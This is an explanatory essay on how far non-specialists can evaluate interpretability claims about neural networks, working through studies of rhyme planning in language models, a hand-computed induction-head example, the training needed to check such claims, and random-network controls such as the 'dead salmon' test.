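# Can non-specialists evaluate interpretability claims about neural networks, and what does that require?

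## What does an interpretability claim say about a network?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs come out right. Developers choose this process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Researchers therefore examine networks after training and report what they find. An interpretability claim is a statement about what some internal part of a network represents or does, offered as an explanation of the network's behaviour.

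Most interpretability claims that reach the public are about language models, which continue a given text. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, so readers need a rough picture of a transformer to understand what these claims are about.

### One line of verse through a transformer

When a model is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break, it first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as the line break. It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that training has fixed for that entry in the vocabulary. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google (anyone can download its weights), has 262,208 entries in its vocabulary, 5,376 numbers in each vector, and 62 layers that the vectors pass through (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*).

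In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. For example, at the line break after a line of verse, one head in layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B directs about 99% of its attention to the last word of the line. The rest of the layer, called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes the vector at each position separately, passing it through simple units called neurons.

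Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that after L layers the vector at a given position is a sum:

x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here x_0 is the token's starting vector, a_1 is what the attention heads of layer 1 add, m_1 is what its MLP adds, and so on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a much later layer can use what an early layer added. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, uses a three-dimensional slice of the stream to track the positions of items in a list, and that the model has trouble copying the right item when that slice holds too many of them.

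After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure. Nothing in the procedure requires the model to choose a rhyme word before reaching the point where it outputs that word, so a claim that it does is interesting.

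The weights stay the same whatever the text, but the numbers the network computes, called activations, change with each input. They include every vector in the residual stream. A human reader can learn nothing from a list of 5,376 activations, and looking at single neurons is of limited help because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that each represent one concept. A common way to find them is to train a second network that imitates parts of the first with only a few features active at a time, out of a very large set. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such a substitute with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight production model of their employer, Anthropic. The features have no names at first, so a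 researcher reads the passages on which a feature is most active and labels it by what they share, such as "rabbit" if all of them are about rabbits.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a task together. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models with Applications to the Financial Services Industry*, summarize the standard example, a group of 26 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. These heads complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John".

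### Four layers in one sentence

Given the carrot line, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Anthropic presented the finding to the general public under the question "Does Claude plan its rhymes?" The answer, in one sentence, is that the model plans its rhyme before writing the line.

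That sentence has four layers (layers of the claim, which have nothing to do with the layers of the network):

1. The measurement: at the line break, some number was high.
2. The causal claim: changing that number changes the rhyme.
3. The interpretation: the number stands for a plan.
4. The generalisation: the model does this as a rule, and other models do too.

It is perfectly possible to accept the measurement and reject everything after it.

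Ma and Rui measured this without feature labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use the activations at one position to predict which word will end the second line, on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In the Gemma-3 family, the probe at the line break was more accurate than a probe one token later, by 0.11 in the model with 1 billion weights and by 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. On ordinary prose, a probe trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. To judge these results, a reader needs ordinary statistics to check the number of test cases, the comparison used and the margin of error.

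Measurements that use features rest on more assumptions. "The rabbit feature was active" includes a label that somebody chose, and the feature belongs to a substitute network that, as Lindsey and colleagues stress, captures the original incompletely and imperfectly. Only a specialist can judge how good the substitute is, but anyone can check the label by reading the passages that activate the feature and seeing whether they are about rabbits.

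A high number may also be idle. The line break comes right after the rhyme word, attention heads copy from there, and so the sound of the word may end up at the line break without anything later making use of it. To find out, someone has to intervene. Ma and Rui ran a model on two first lines, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They took the activation at one position in the "fear" run, pasted it into the "fright" run, and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". Over five such pairs, pasting at the line break of Gemma-3-27B switched the rhyme in 63% of completions at the best layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, it hardly ever did so at any layer, although probes could read the rhyme there just as they could in Gemma. (Pasting at the rhyme word itself worked in all three.)

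The corresponding evidence for Claude comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the injected word. For example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

The logic is the same as in any experiment. A reader who can follow a drug trial can follow it, and can ask about controls, the comparisons that would come out differently if the explanation were false. But some mistakes are hard to avoid without technical knowledge. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on other features before that layer match their wiring diagram by construction. A reader who did not know this would mistakenly count the match as evidence. The researchers point this out themselves and rely mostly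 on what happens to the model's output.

Showing that a representation inside a model causes a later output is not enough to show that the model is planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its output far ahead, yet counting by twos requires no plan. For a model to be planning, they require that an internal representation of a future word cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and also cause it to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin that forms at the word "Texas" may well bring about "Austin", but the model would have written "is" anyway, so there is no backward planning. By contrast, when the 14-billion-weight Qwen-3 model is given "Someone who handles financial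 records is", a feature for "accountant" pushes it to write "an" where it would otherwise tend to write "a".

When writing couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models met the forward condition but mostly failed the backward one. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards a new rhyme. The rhyme often changed, but the steered line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line had.

Deciding whether this deserves the word "planning" takes no mathematics, and a philosopher or psychologist may well argue the question better than an engineer. But someone who has never worked with transformers is unlikely to think of rival explanations. For example, the "accountant" vector might simply lie close to the vector for "an" and raise that word's score directly, with no intermediate step that deals with articles. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing the model's other features. Most of the effect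 disappeared, so the direct route cannot explain all of it.

The generalisation raises two questions, whether the finding holds for other poems and whether it holds for other models. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They cannot tell whether the other half involved no planning or whether their substitute network lacked the right features. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their case studies "existence proofs". The claim "Claude plans its rhymes" is stronger than this evidence supports because it omits "sometimes".

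Papers on other models seem to disagree. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls implicit planning universal, but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) says it is not. When Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same carrot line, it produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no sign of planning in that output.

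| Study | Models | What counts as planning a rhyme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for the end word are active at the line break, and changing them changes both the end word and the words before it | Plans, with evidence in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature points to a later word; suppressing it changes the next word and some word in between, and removes the later word | Improvises |
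| Maar and colleagues | 23 open-weight models, 1 to 32 billion weights | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line leads up to its rhyme | All plan, small models more weakly |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Forward and backward planning | Larger models plan forward, hardly any backward |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion weights | Pasting in another activation at the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |

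Much of the contradiction is in the third column. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui see the same thing in most of their models but describe it as conditioning on the rhyme word, which is less than they require of a planning site. At the line break itself, Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's result fairly well. The two teams largely agree about what happens when one intervenes on these networks, though they would summarize it differently.

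However, Maar and colleagues also took finished second lines, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model supply the missing word. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the words leading up to the rhyme do seem to set it up. Hanna and Ameisen used a different test to look for this preparation in Qwen-3 and found little. They report that their automatic search for rhyme features had only moderate recall, so they may have steered too few features to reveal the effect, or the effect may be weak in Qwen-3. A reader without special training can notice that the two results differ but would need a specialist to decide between them.

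### Understanding, evaluating, reproducing, trusting

A reader understands a claim if they can restate it and say what they would expect to see if it were true. (Sharkey and colleagues write instead about understanding a network, by which they mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.) To evaluate a claim, the reader judges how well the evidence supports each of its layers and where that support ends. The result is seldom a yes or a no. For the rhyme claim, a reader might conclude that there is good evidence that certain features influence the last word in the poems tested, decent evidence that they shape the words before it, and little ground for saying anything about poems in general.

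To reproduce a claim, a reader needs the network's weights, the code and the hardware to get the result again. Hanna and Ameisen write that reproducing their result takes a graphics processor with at least 40 gigabytes of memory, about a day of computing on a much larger one, and preferably 3 terabytes of disk space. Maar and colleagues write that outsiders cannot independently reproduce the Claude finding, because the model is proprietary and the method is so complex.

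Trusting a claim means being prepared to act on it. An official might rely on a laboratory's report because the laboratory's earlier reports held up. That trust may be reasonable, but the official has not evaluated the report's claims.

These four don't always occur together in practice. A student could rerun Ma and Rui's probes on Llama-3.1-70B and reproduce the accuracy to the second decimal, but fail to evaluate the claim and wrongly conclude that the model stores its plan at the line break. A careful reader with no computer could evaluate the claim by noticing that the 63% for Gemma rests on five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, and discounting it accordingly.

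### Three kinds of non-specialist

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for a person's purposes. How opaque a network is therefore depends on what that person knows and wants to know. The opacity of a claim about a network depends on the reader in the same way, and "non-specialist" covers people who lack quite different kinds of knowledge.

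Lay people, including many officials and journalists, have no relevant training. They can still read the passages behind a feature label, compare a headline with the numbers under it, and notice that the researchers chose the word "plan."

An expert in another field brings a method or knowledge of a body of rules. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into functional parts, locating functions and manipulating the parts systematically. Neuroscientists already do this with brains, and they know that a region can be active during a task without contributing to it. Lawyers are used to working out what a word commits its user to. Under the European Union's AI Act, which Kästner and Crook quote, the human overseer of a high-risk system should "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", and whether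 a finding about a circuit helps to satisfy that clause is partly a legal question. Golgoon and colleagues, who worked at the American lender Discover Financial Services, traced which attention heads of GPT-2 Small matter when it identifies possible breaches of fair-lending law. A compliance officer can tell whether the test prompts resemble real breaches, but cannot tell whether head 3 in layer 11 does what the researchers say it does.

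A machine-learning engineer who does not work on interpretability can still read the code. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama treat them as one. A script that steps back one token from the line break therefore lands on the rhyme word in Llama but on the comma in Gemma, where pasting activations has almost no effect. An engineer would check for this mistake, which a neuroscientist would not know was possible. But the engineer's habits can also mislead. In everyday machine learning, a classifier succeeds if it scores well on data it has not seen, and an engineer may judge a probe the same way because it is a classifier. On Llama-3.1-70B, the probes scored well at a position where changing the activation did not change the rhyme.

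## How much mathematics does it take to check a claim about an attention circuit?

An attention circuit consists of attention heads. Claims about these circuits are a good test of how much mathematics a reader needs, because a head does only a few matrix multiplications and researchers can write all of them down. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next.

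Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* after analyzing transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an MLP. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much bigger claim that these heads may account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They use "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones. Checking how much the heads matter takes surprisingly little mathematics, although checking how they work takes some linear algebra.

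### The two matrix products

A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. At every token position, the head multiplies the residual-stream vector x by the first three to get a query, a key and a value. The score between position i and an earlier position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The head averages the values in these proportions, and W_O converts the average into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i.

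score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

output(i) = sum over all j of share(i, j) × (W_O W_V) x_j

The formulas omit a constant that scales the scores because it doesn't affect the argument. W_Q and W_K matter only through their product W_QᵀW_K, and W_V and W_O only through W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues therefore analyze a head using these two products. The query-key product determines where the head attends, and the output-value product determines what it copies from there.

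The two products have different functions, so they can be studied separately. Elhage and colleagues imagine two runs of a model without MLPs, recording the attention shares in the first and holding them fixed in the second. In the second run, the score of each possible next token is then a plain sum of contributions from the tokens in the text.

Readers can't interpret either product directly, because its rows and columns correspond to unnamed directions in the residual stream. In a one-layer model, however, multiplying each product by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For example, one entry in the query-key table is the score with which "in" attends back to "keep", and one entry in the output-value table is the amount by which attending to "keep" raises the score for "mind".

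Reading the tables can lead to predictions that nobody would otherwise have thought of. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because its output-value table is the same whether it attends from "in" or from "at". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such mistakes in their one-layer models. Predicting them took matrix algebra, but a reader who doesn't know any can still understand the prediction and look for the mistakes.

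Still, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding these tables to understanding what it means to query a large database. The procedure is fully understood, but there are too many entries for anyone to hold in their head.

### C A B A by hand

In the sequence C A B A, an induction head at the last A should attend to B, because B follows an earlier A. A single head cannot do this alone, because its score depends only on the vectors at the two positions, and B's vector at first contains nothing about the token before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has to supply this information. It attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there, so that every position stores both its current token and its previous one. The induction head then uses the previous tokens as keys. Elhage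 and colleagues use the term K-composition for cases where an earlier head's output goes into a later head's keys.

Let A be (1, 0, 0), B be (0, 1, 0) and C be (0, 0, 1). Each position's vector lists the current token first and the previous token second, so the B at position 3, which follows an A, has the vector (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The query at the last position is its current token, (1, 0, 0), and the key at each position is its previous token. The dot product of the query and a key is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose the head's weights multiply this by 5, so that a match scores 5 and a non-match scores 0.

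| Position | Current token | Previous token | Score from the last A | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 4 | A | B | 0 | 0.007 |

Softmax gives B a share of e^5/(e^5 + 3), or about 0.98, because e^5 is about 148.4 and e^0 is 1. The output-value product then copies the current token from each position in proportion to its share. The head adds 0.980 to the score for B, 0.013 to the score for A, which appears at two positions, and 0.007 to the score for C, so the prediction is B.

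Changing the earlier B to C gives C A C A. The token before position 3 is still A, so the scores and shares stay the same. But the head now copies C from position 3, so C gets 0.987, B gets nothing, and the prediction changes from B to C. A model that had only learned in training that B tends to come after A would still predict B.

Changing the earlier A instead, to get C C B A, leaves no match. All four scores are 0, each position gets a quarter of the attention, and the head's top prediction is C, only because C occurs twice. The heads that Elhage and colleagues found handle this case better. When there is no earlier copy of the current token, they attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

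A real head has to give the matching position a much higher score than this one does. A score of 5 is enough for four positions, but in a text of 512 tokens the one matching position would get 148.4/(148.4 + 511), or about 0.23, of the attention. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied can process 8,192 tokens. A single match would need a score of about 12.9 to get 0.98 of the attention in a text of that length.

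The textbook description captures only part of what a real induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reports a test of this in a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group found induction heads in its own models, which had only two layers, replaced their attention scores with idealized ones, and measured how much of each head's contribution to prediction remained. For the previous-token head, the idealized version recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule much like the one above (attend to exact matches and to the first token) recovered about 65%. Matching on the last two tokens as well as on the last one raised this to about 75%, so even the improved rule misses about a quarter of the head's contribution.

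### What each level of skill allows

A reader can check claims about induction heads in five ways, each of which takes more skill than the one before.

| What the reader does | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Tests the model's behaviour on repeated random tokens | No mathematics |
| Reads an attention plot | No mathematics, but some instruction |
| Follows the vectors and dot products | School algebra for the example above, a course in linear algebra for the papers |
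| Runs an intervention in code | Python and an open-weight model |
| Judges whether the method suits the model | Experience with research on transformers |

To test the behaviour, one can type a string of unrelated words such as "lamp Tuesday gravel seven lamp" and see whether the model continues with "Tuesday". The words should be random because a model can often guess the next word of ordinary prose from its general knowledge of the language. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, a lucky guess on a random sequence is almost impossible. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times and considered this probably the hardest test they could give their theory. The output shows only that the model as a whole can continue a repeated pattern, so one has to look inside the model to tell whether a head is responsible, and which one.

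An attention plot shows, for one head and one text, how much each position attends to every earlier one. On a passage that occurs twice in a row, an induction head produces a diagonal line, because each token in the second copy attends to the token after its counterpart in the first. It takes a minute to explain to a lay person how to recognize this line. In another comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reports using such plots on public models. He found that head 20 in layer 21 of GPT2-XL shows the pattern for virtually every token of a repeated paragraph from *Harry Potter*.

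But plots can mislead. In the C A B A example, changing the earlier A to another token destroyed the match, even though that A gets only 0.7% of the attention in the plot, because the previous-token head had already copied the A to the next position. Elhage and colleagues use induction heads to warn against reading plots naively. They also multiply each share of attention by the length of the vector that the head moves, because otherwise the token a head attends to when it has nothing to match would look important.

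A plot also cannot show how a head finds its target. Some induction heads in GPT-2 seem to use a different method, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. In C A B A, an earlier head would attend from the last A to the first one and copy its position, which is 2. The induction head would then add one and attend to position 3. Its plot would look the same as before, with nearly all the attention on B.

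Elhage and colleagues used the term "induction head" loosely for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by behaviour alone. On repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current token, and it makes that token more likely. They changed the definition because analysing the weights becomes much more complicated in large models. Readers should therefore take a claim that a large model contains induction heads as a claim about what these heads do, unless the researchers say more.

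Linear algebra allows a reader to follow claims that researchers make from the weights. To tell whether a head copies, for instance, Elhage and colleagues boil its billions of output-value entries down to eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix merely stretches or shrinks (or flips), and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If an eigenvalue of the output-value table is positive, there is some mixture of tokens that raises its own score, which is roughly what copying means. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copy. They call the measure strong evidence but no proof, and a matrix with two rows is enough to show why:

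| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score of token 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Effect on the score of token 2 | 2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to token 1 makes token 1 less likely, because it lowers the score of token 1 and raises that of token 2. Anyone who has taken a first course in linear algebra can verify this in a few lines.

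The same course helps a reader understand a mistake in the original paper, though it would hardly have been enough to find it. One diagram showed how strongly the heads in the second layer of a model draw on those in the first. In it, several induction heads all relied on one previous-token head. After publication, the researchers discovered a bug in their own software library. To save computing time, the library reordered the matrices in a product, which is harmless for eigenvalues but not for the measure of size they were using. The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the connection that the theory predicted and to filter out others. The corrected diagram still has that connection, but it also shows two of the induction heads relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Readers of the published diagram could not have noticed the error, however good their mathematics,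 because it was in the code.

Code also lets a reader intervene, and one intervention can separate two mechanisms that look alike in the attention plot. Suppose the reader erases the previous-token information stored at position 3 of the original sequence, C A B A. If the head works by K-composition, its match disappears, each position gets a quarter of the attention, and the prediction changes from B to A. If it works by pointer arithmetic, the erasure has no effect, because the information that matters is at position 4. In real models, researchers remove a head's entire output or paste in activations from a different run (activation patching), as Ma and Rui did with their rhymes.

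The code for removing a head is short, but the result is easy to misinterpret. If removing the head changes little, it may be unused, or another head may be doing the same job. Models usually form several induction heads, and *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* examines why they do and how the heads depend on each other.

It is harder to judge whether a method suits a model, because the relevant facts are often in a footnote or another paper. For example, searching the weights for a link to a previous-token head is a good way to find induction heads in Anthropic's small models. But GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream and Anthropic's models do not, so the same search would miss the pointer heads in GPT-2 without giving the user any sign that it had.

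In Olsson and colleagues' experiments on small models, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning, as expected, but removing most of the other heads seemed to increase it. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the prediction error is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of the language and from the preceding text. A model that has lost some of its general knowledge does worse overall, but the preceding text now makes more of a difference, so the score goes up. A reader needs only subtraction to follow this explanation, but needs experience to suspect the measure in the first place.

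### How long it takes to learn

ARENA, a free course for people who want to work on AI safety, sets aside eight days for a chapter in which students build a transformer from scratch, locate induction heads in a two-layer model and find the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. The chapter has since grown, and by August 2026 it was the largest of the course's five, with 12 sets of exercises, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*.

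Someone who wants to learn only about induction heads can be quicker. *ARENA learning experience* reports three hours on the transformer exercise and five on the introduction to interpretability, which covers induction heads. The blogger had already worked through exercises on optimization and backpropagation (the procedure that computes how to adjust the weights in training), and found some of the material hard and skipped parts of it. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, by the same blogger, reports that this task took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

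Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers and has since supervised many newcomers, recommends spending no more than a month on the basics. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he assumes that readers already know some Python and basic machine learning. By the end of the month, they should be able to program the core techniques, including activation patching and probes, on a model such as GPT-2 Small. They then spend two to four weeks on practice projects of one to five days each. In another guide, Nanda and Smith put linear algebra at the top of the list of skills and write that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required."

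Nanda is much less definite about judgement. He calls experimental design a deep skill and doesn't know how to teach it except through experience. Intuition for which ideas are promising takes even longer to develop, because a researcher may not learn for months whether an idea was good. He warns that novices often become confident in a line of research well before they can tell when that confidence is misplaced. He also warns that feeling convinced of a hypothesis is very different from the hypothesis being true.

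All these estimates are for people who want to do research and are motivated to learn how, often with weeks free to do it. Nanda also describes himself as incredibly biased in favour of the field. Still, going by these estimates, somebody who can program needs a matter of weeks to get from following an argument about a head to running the experiment, and far longer to become a good judge of experiments. A journalist who only wants to follow the C A B A example needs a calculator with an exponential key and probably an afternoon.

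### When there are 1,600 heads

The largest model in Olsson and colleagues' study has 13 billion weights and 40 layers with 40 heads each. That makes 1,600 heads and about 1.25 million pairs of heads in different layers. In every pair, the earlier head can influence the later one's queries, keys or values, which makes too many possible interactions for anyone to check by hand.

Researchers also can't simply have a computer multiply everything out, because an MLP does more than add and multiply. It passes its numbers through a curved function, so one cannot merge it with its neighbours into a single matrix. MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights of a standard transformer. In a February 2023 note on developments since the first paper, co-author Chris Olah calls the lack of progress on MLPs the paper's biggest weakness. He and his colleagues suspected that the obstacle was superposition,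 in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The note lists a good deal of later work on this idea, as well as rival theories.

Olsson and colleagues therefore had to argue indirectly about large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that in-context learning appears abruptly, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The gap in prediction error (measured in nats) between the 50th and the 500th token grows from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stays there. Induction heads form in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot have induction heads, show little of this increase.

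A model's predictions on the *Harry Potter* paragraph support the connection. During this window, the model gets much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before. In the C A B A example, this gives B access to the A before it without an earlier layer, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. If induction heads drive in-context learning, the jump should now also occur in one-layer models, and it did. In deeper models, it came earlier than before.

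The most direct way to test whether in-context learning comes from induction heads is to remove the heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning does seem to come from them. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models, which will interest readers most. By their formula, removing every head in turn takes about ten thousand times as much compute in a model with a thousand times as many weights.

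"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational in large models. The rival explanation it presents as most compelling is that large models have room for many other combinations of heads, which might form at the same time as induction heads and together account for more of the in-context learning.

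An epidemiologist who has never multiplied two matrices can evaluate most of this argument, which is about whether two things that appear together are cause and effect, what else might have appeared at the same time, and how far a result in small models carries over to large ones. Such a reader might also notice that Olsson and colleagues trained almost all their models on the same text in the same order, so the 34 cases are less independent than they look. They might also question a measure of in-context learning that gives a two-layer model about the same score as one with 13 billion weights. Olsson and colleagues find this strange too, and their explanation is that large models gain most of their advantage within the first few tokens, well before the 50th, where the measure starts.

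A careful reader can also check much of what is said about the examples from the large model. Olsson and colleagues present three heads that copy random sequences but also do something more abstract, such as helping to translate between English, French and German. They write that all three score highly on their tests for matching and copying. The translation head scores 0.85 for matching but only 0.20 for copying, and judging whether 0.20 is high requires comparing it with the scores of other heads, which they plot in an appendix. Their table lists another of the three heads at layer 8, but the text puts it at layer 26. Any reader can notice this discrepancy, but resolving it requires access to the model.

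Nanda no longer expects the first paper's approach to scale up. He thinks models have some high-level structure that humans can understand, plus a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. Making a whole model understandable by reverse-engineering it therefore seems to him "basically doomed", though he is optimistic about partial explanations that are useful in practice.

Recent claims about large models tend to be about features, so a reader checking them may have no head matrices to multiply. In one of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With a different instruction, or none, it gave the correct answer. Using only this one prompt, the researchers traced the change through features for preschool-age children and for role-playing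 as a child to a feature for "I don't know". They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

Changing one thing and predicting what will follow also works for a claim like this, though the arithmetic of C A B A does not help. The researchers tripled the strength of a single feature related to children speaking and asked the model how old it was. Its normal response is that it is an AI created by Anthropic, but with the feature tripled its response was "I'm 5 years old!"

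## Which controls separate a real mechanism from a plausible story?

The reply "I'm 5 years old!" is persuasive because it fits the researchers' explanation so well. That fit is weak evidence, though, if the same method would also produce a plausible story about a network with nothing in it to explain. Researchers can check this by running the method on such a network.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. At the usual threshold, about 5% of tests on pure noise come out positive, so 10,000 tests produce around 500 false hits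 unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem and some deeper ones. They randomized the weights of BERT, an older Google language model, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for internal numbers that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some when they didn't apply the correction, which should remove such hits.

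The correction doesn't help with probes, however. The same researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from each layer of the trained BERT, then did the same with 100 copies that had random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

A random network still contains information about film reviews because its weights are fixed once drawn. The token "awful" gets the same starting vector every time, and the random layers scramble it in a consistent way, so a probe can learn to recognize the result. The probe is in effect detecting the words of the review, and its accuracy is little evidence of what the network has learned to do with them.

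The statistics behind this comparison are simple. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If six of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 7/101, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none match it, p is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, but only if all of them do worse than the trained one.

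BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite failing this test, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it has. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues also tested the claim that language models contain a map of the world. They trained probes on Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The starting vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After a pass through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was far too large to be chance. So the layers add something to the map, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest, because most of the map is already in the starting vectors.

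Besides probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks: maps of which parts of an input mattered, the automatic search for features, the search for circuits, and causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm.

### Where the test comes from

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the random-network test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. If the map looks the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random ones, it can't reflect anything the network learned.

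"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, block by block, starting at the output. At each step, it compared the saliency maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced practically the same map throughout. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed.

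Some methods produced visually misleading maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs in the map, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the classification, no longer correlated with the original. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a neural network. A map that outlines the bird looks right to viewers because they can see the bird in the image themselves.

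They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which memorized over 95% of their training examples but could only guess about new images. If a network is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the method still gives the same explanation, then the method never explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

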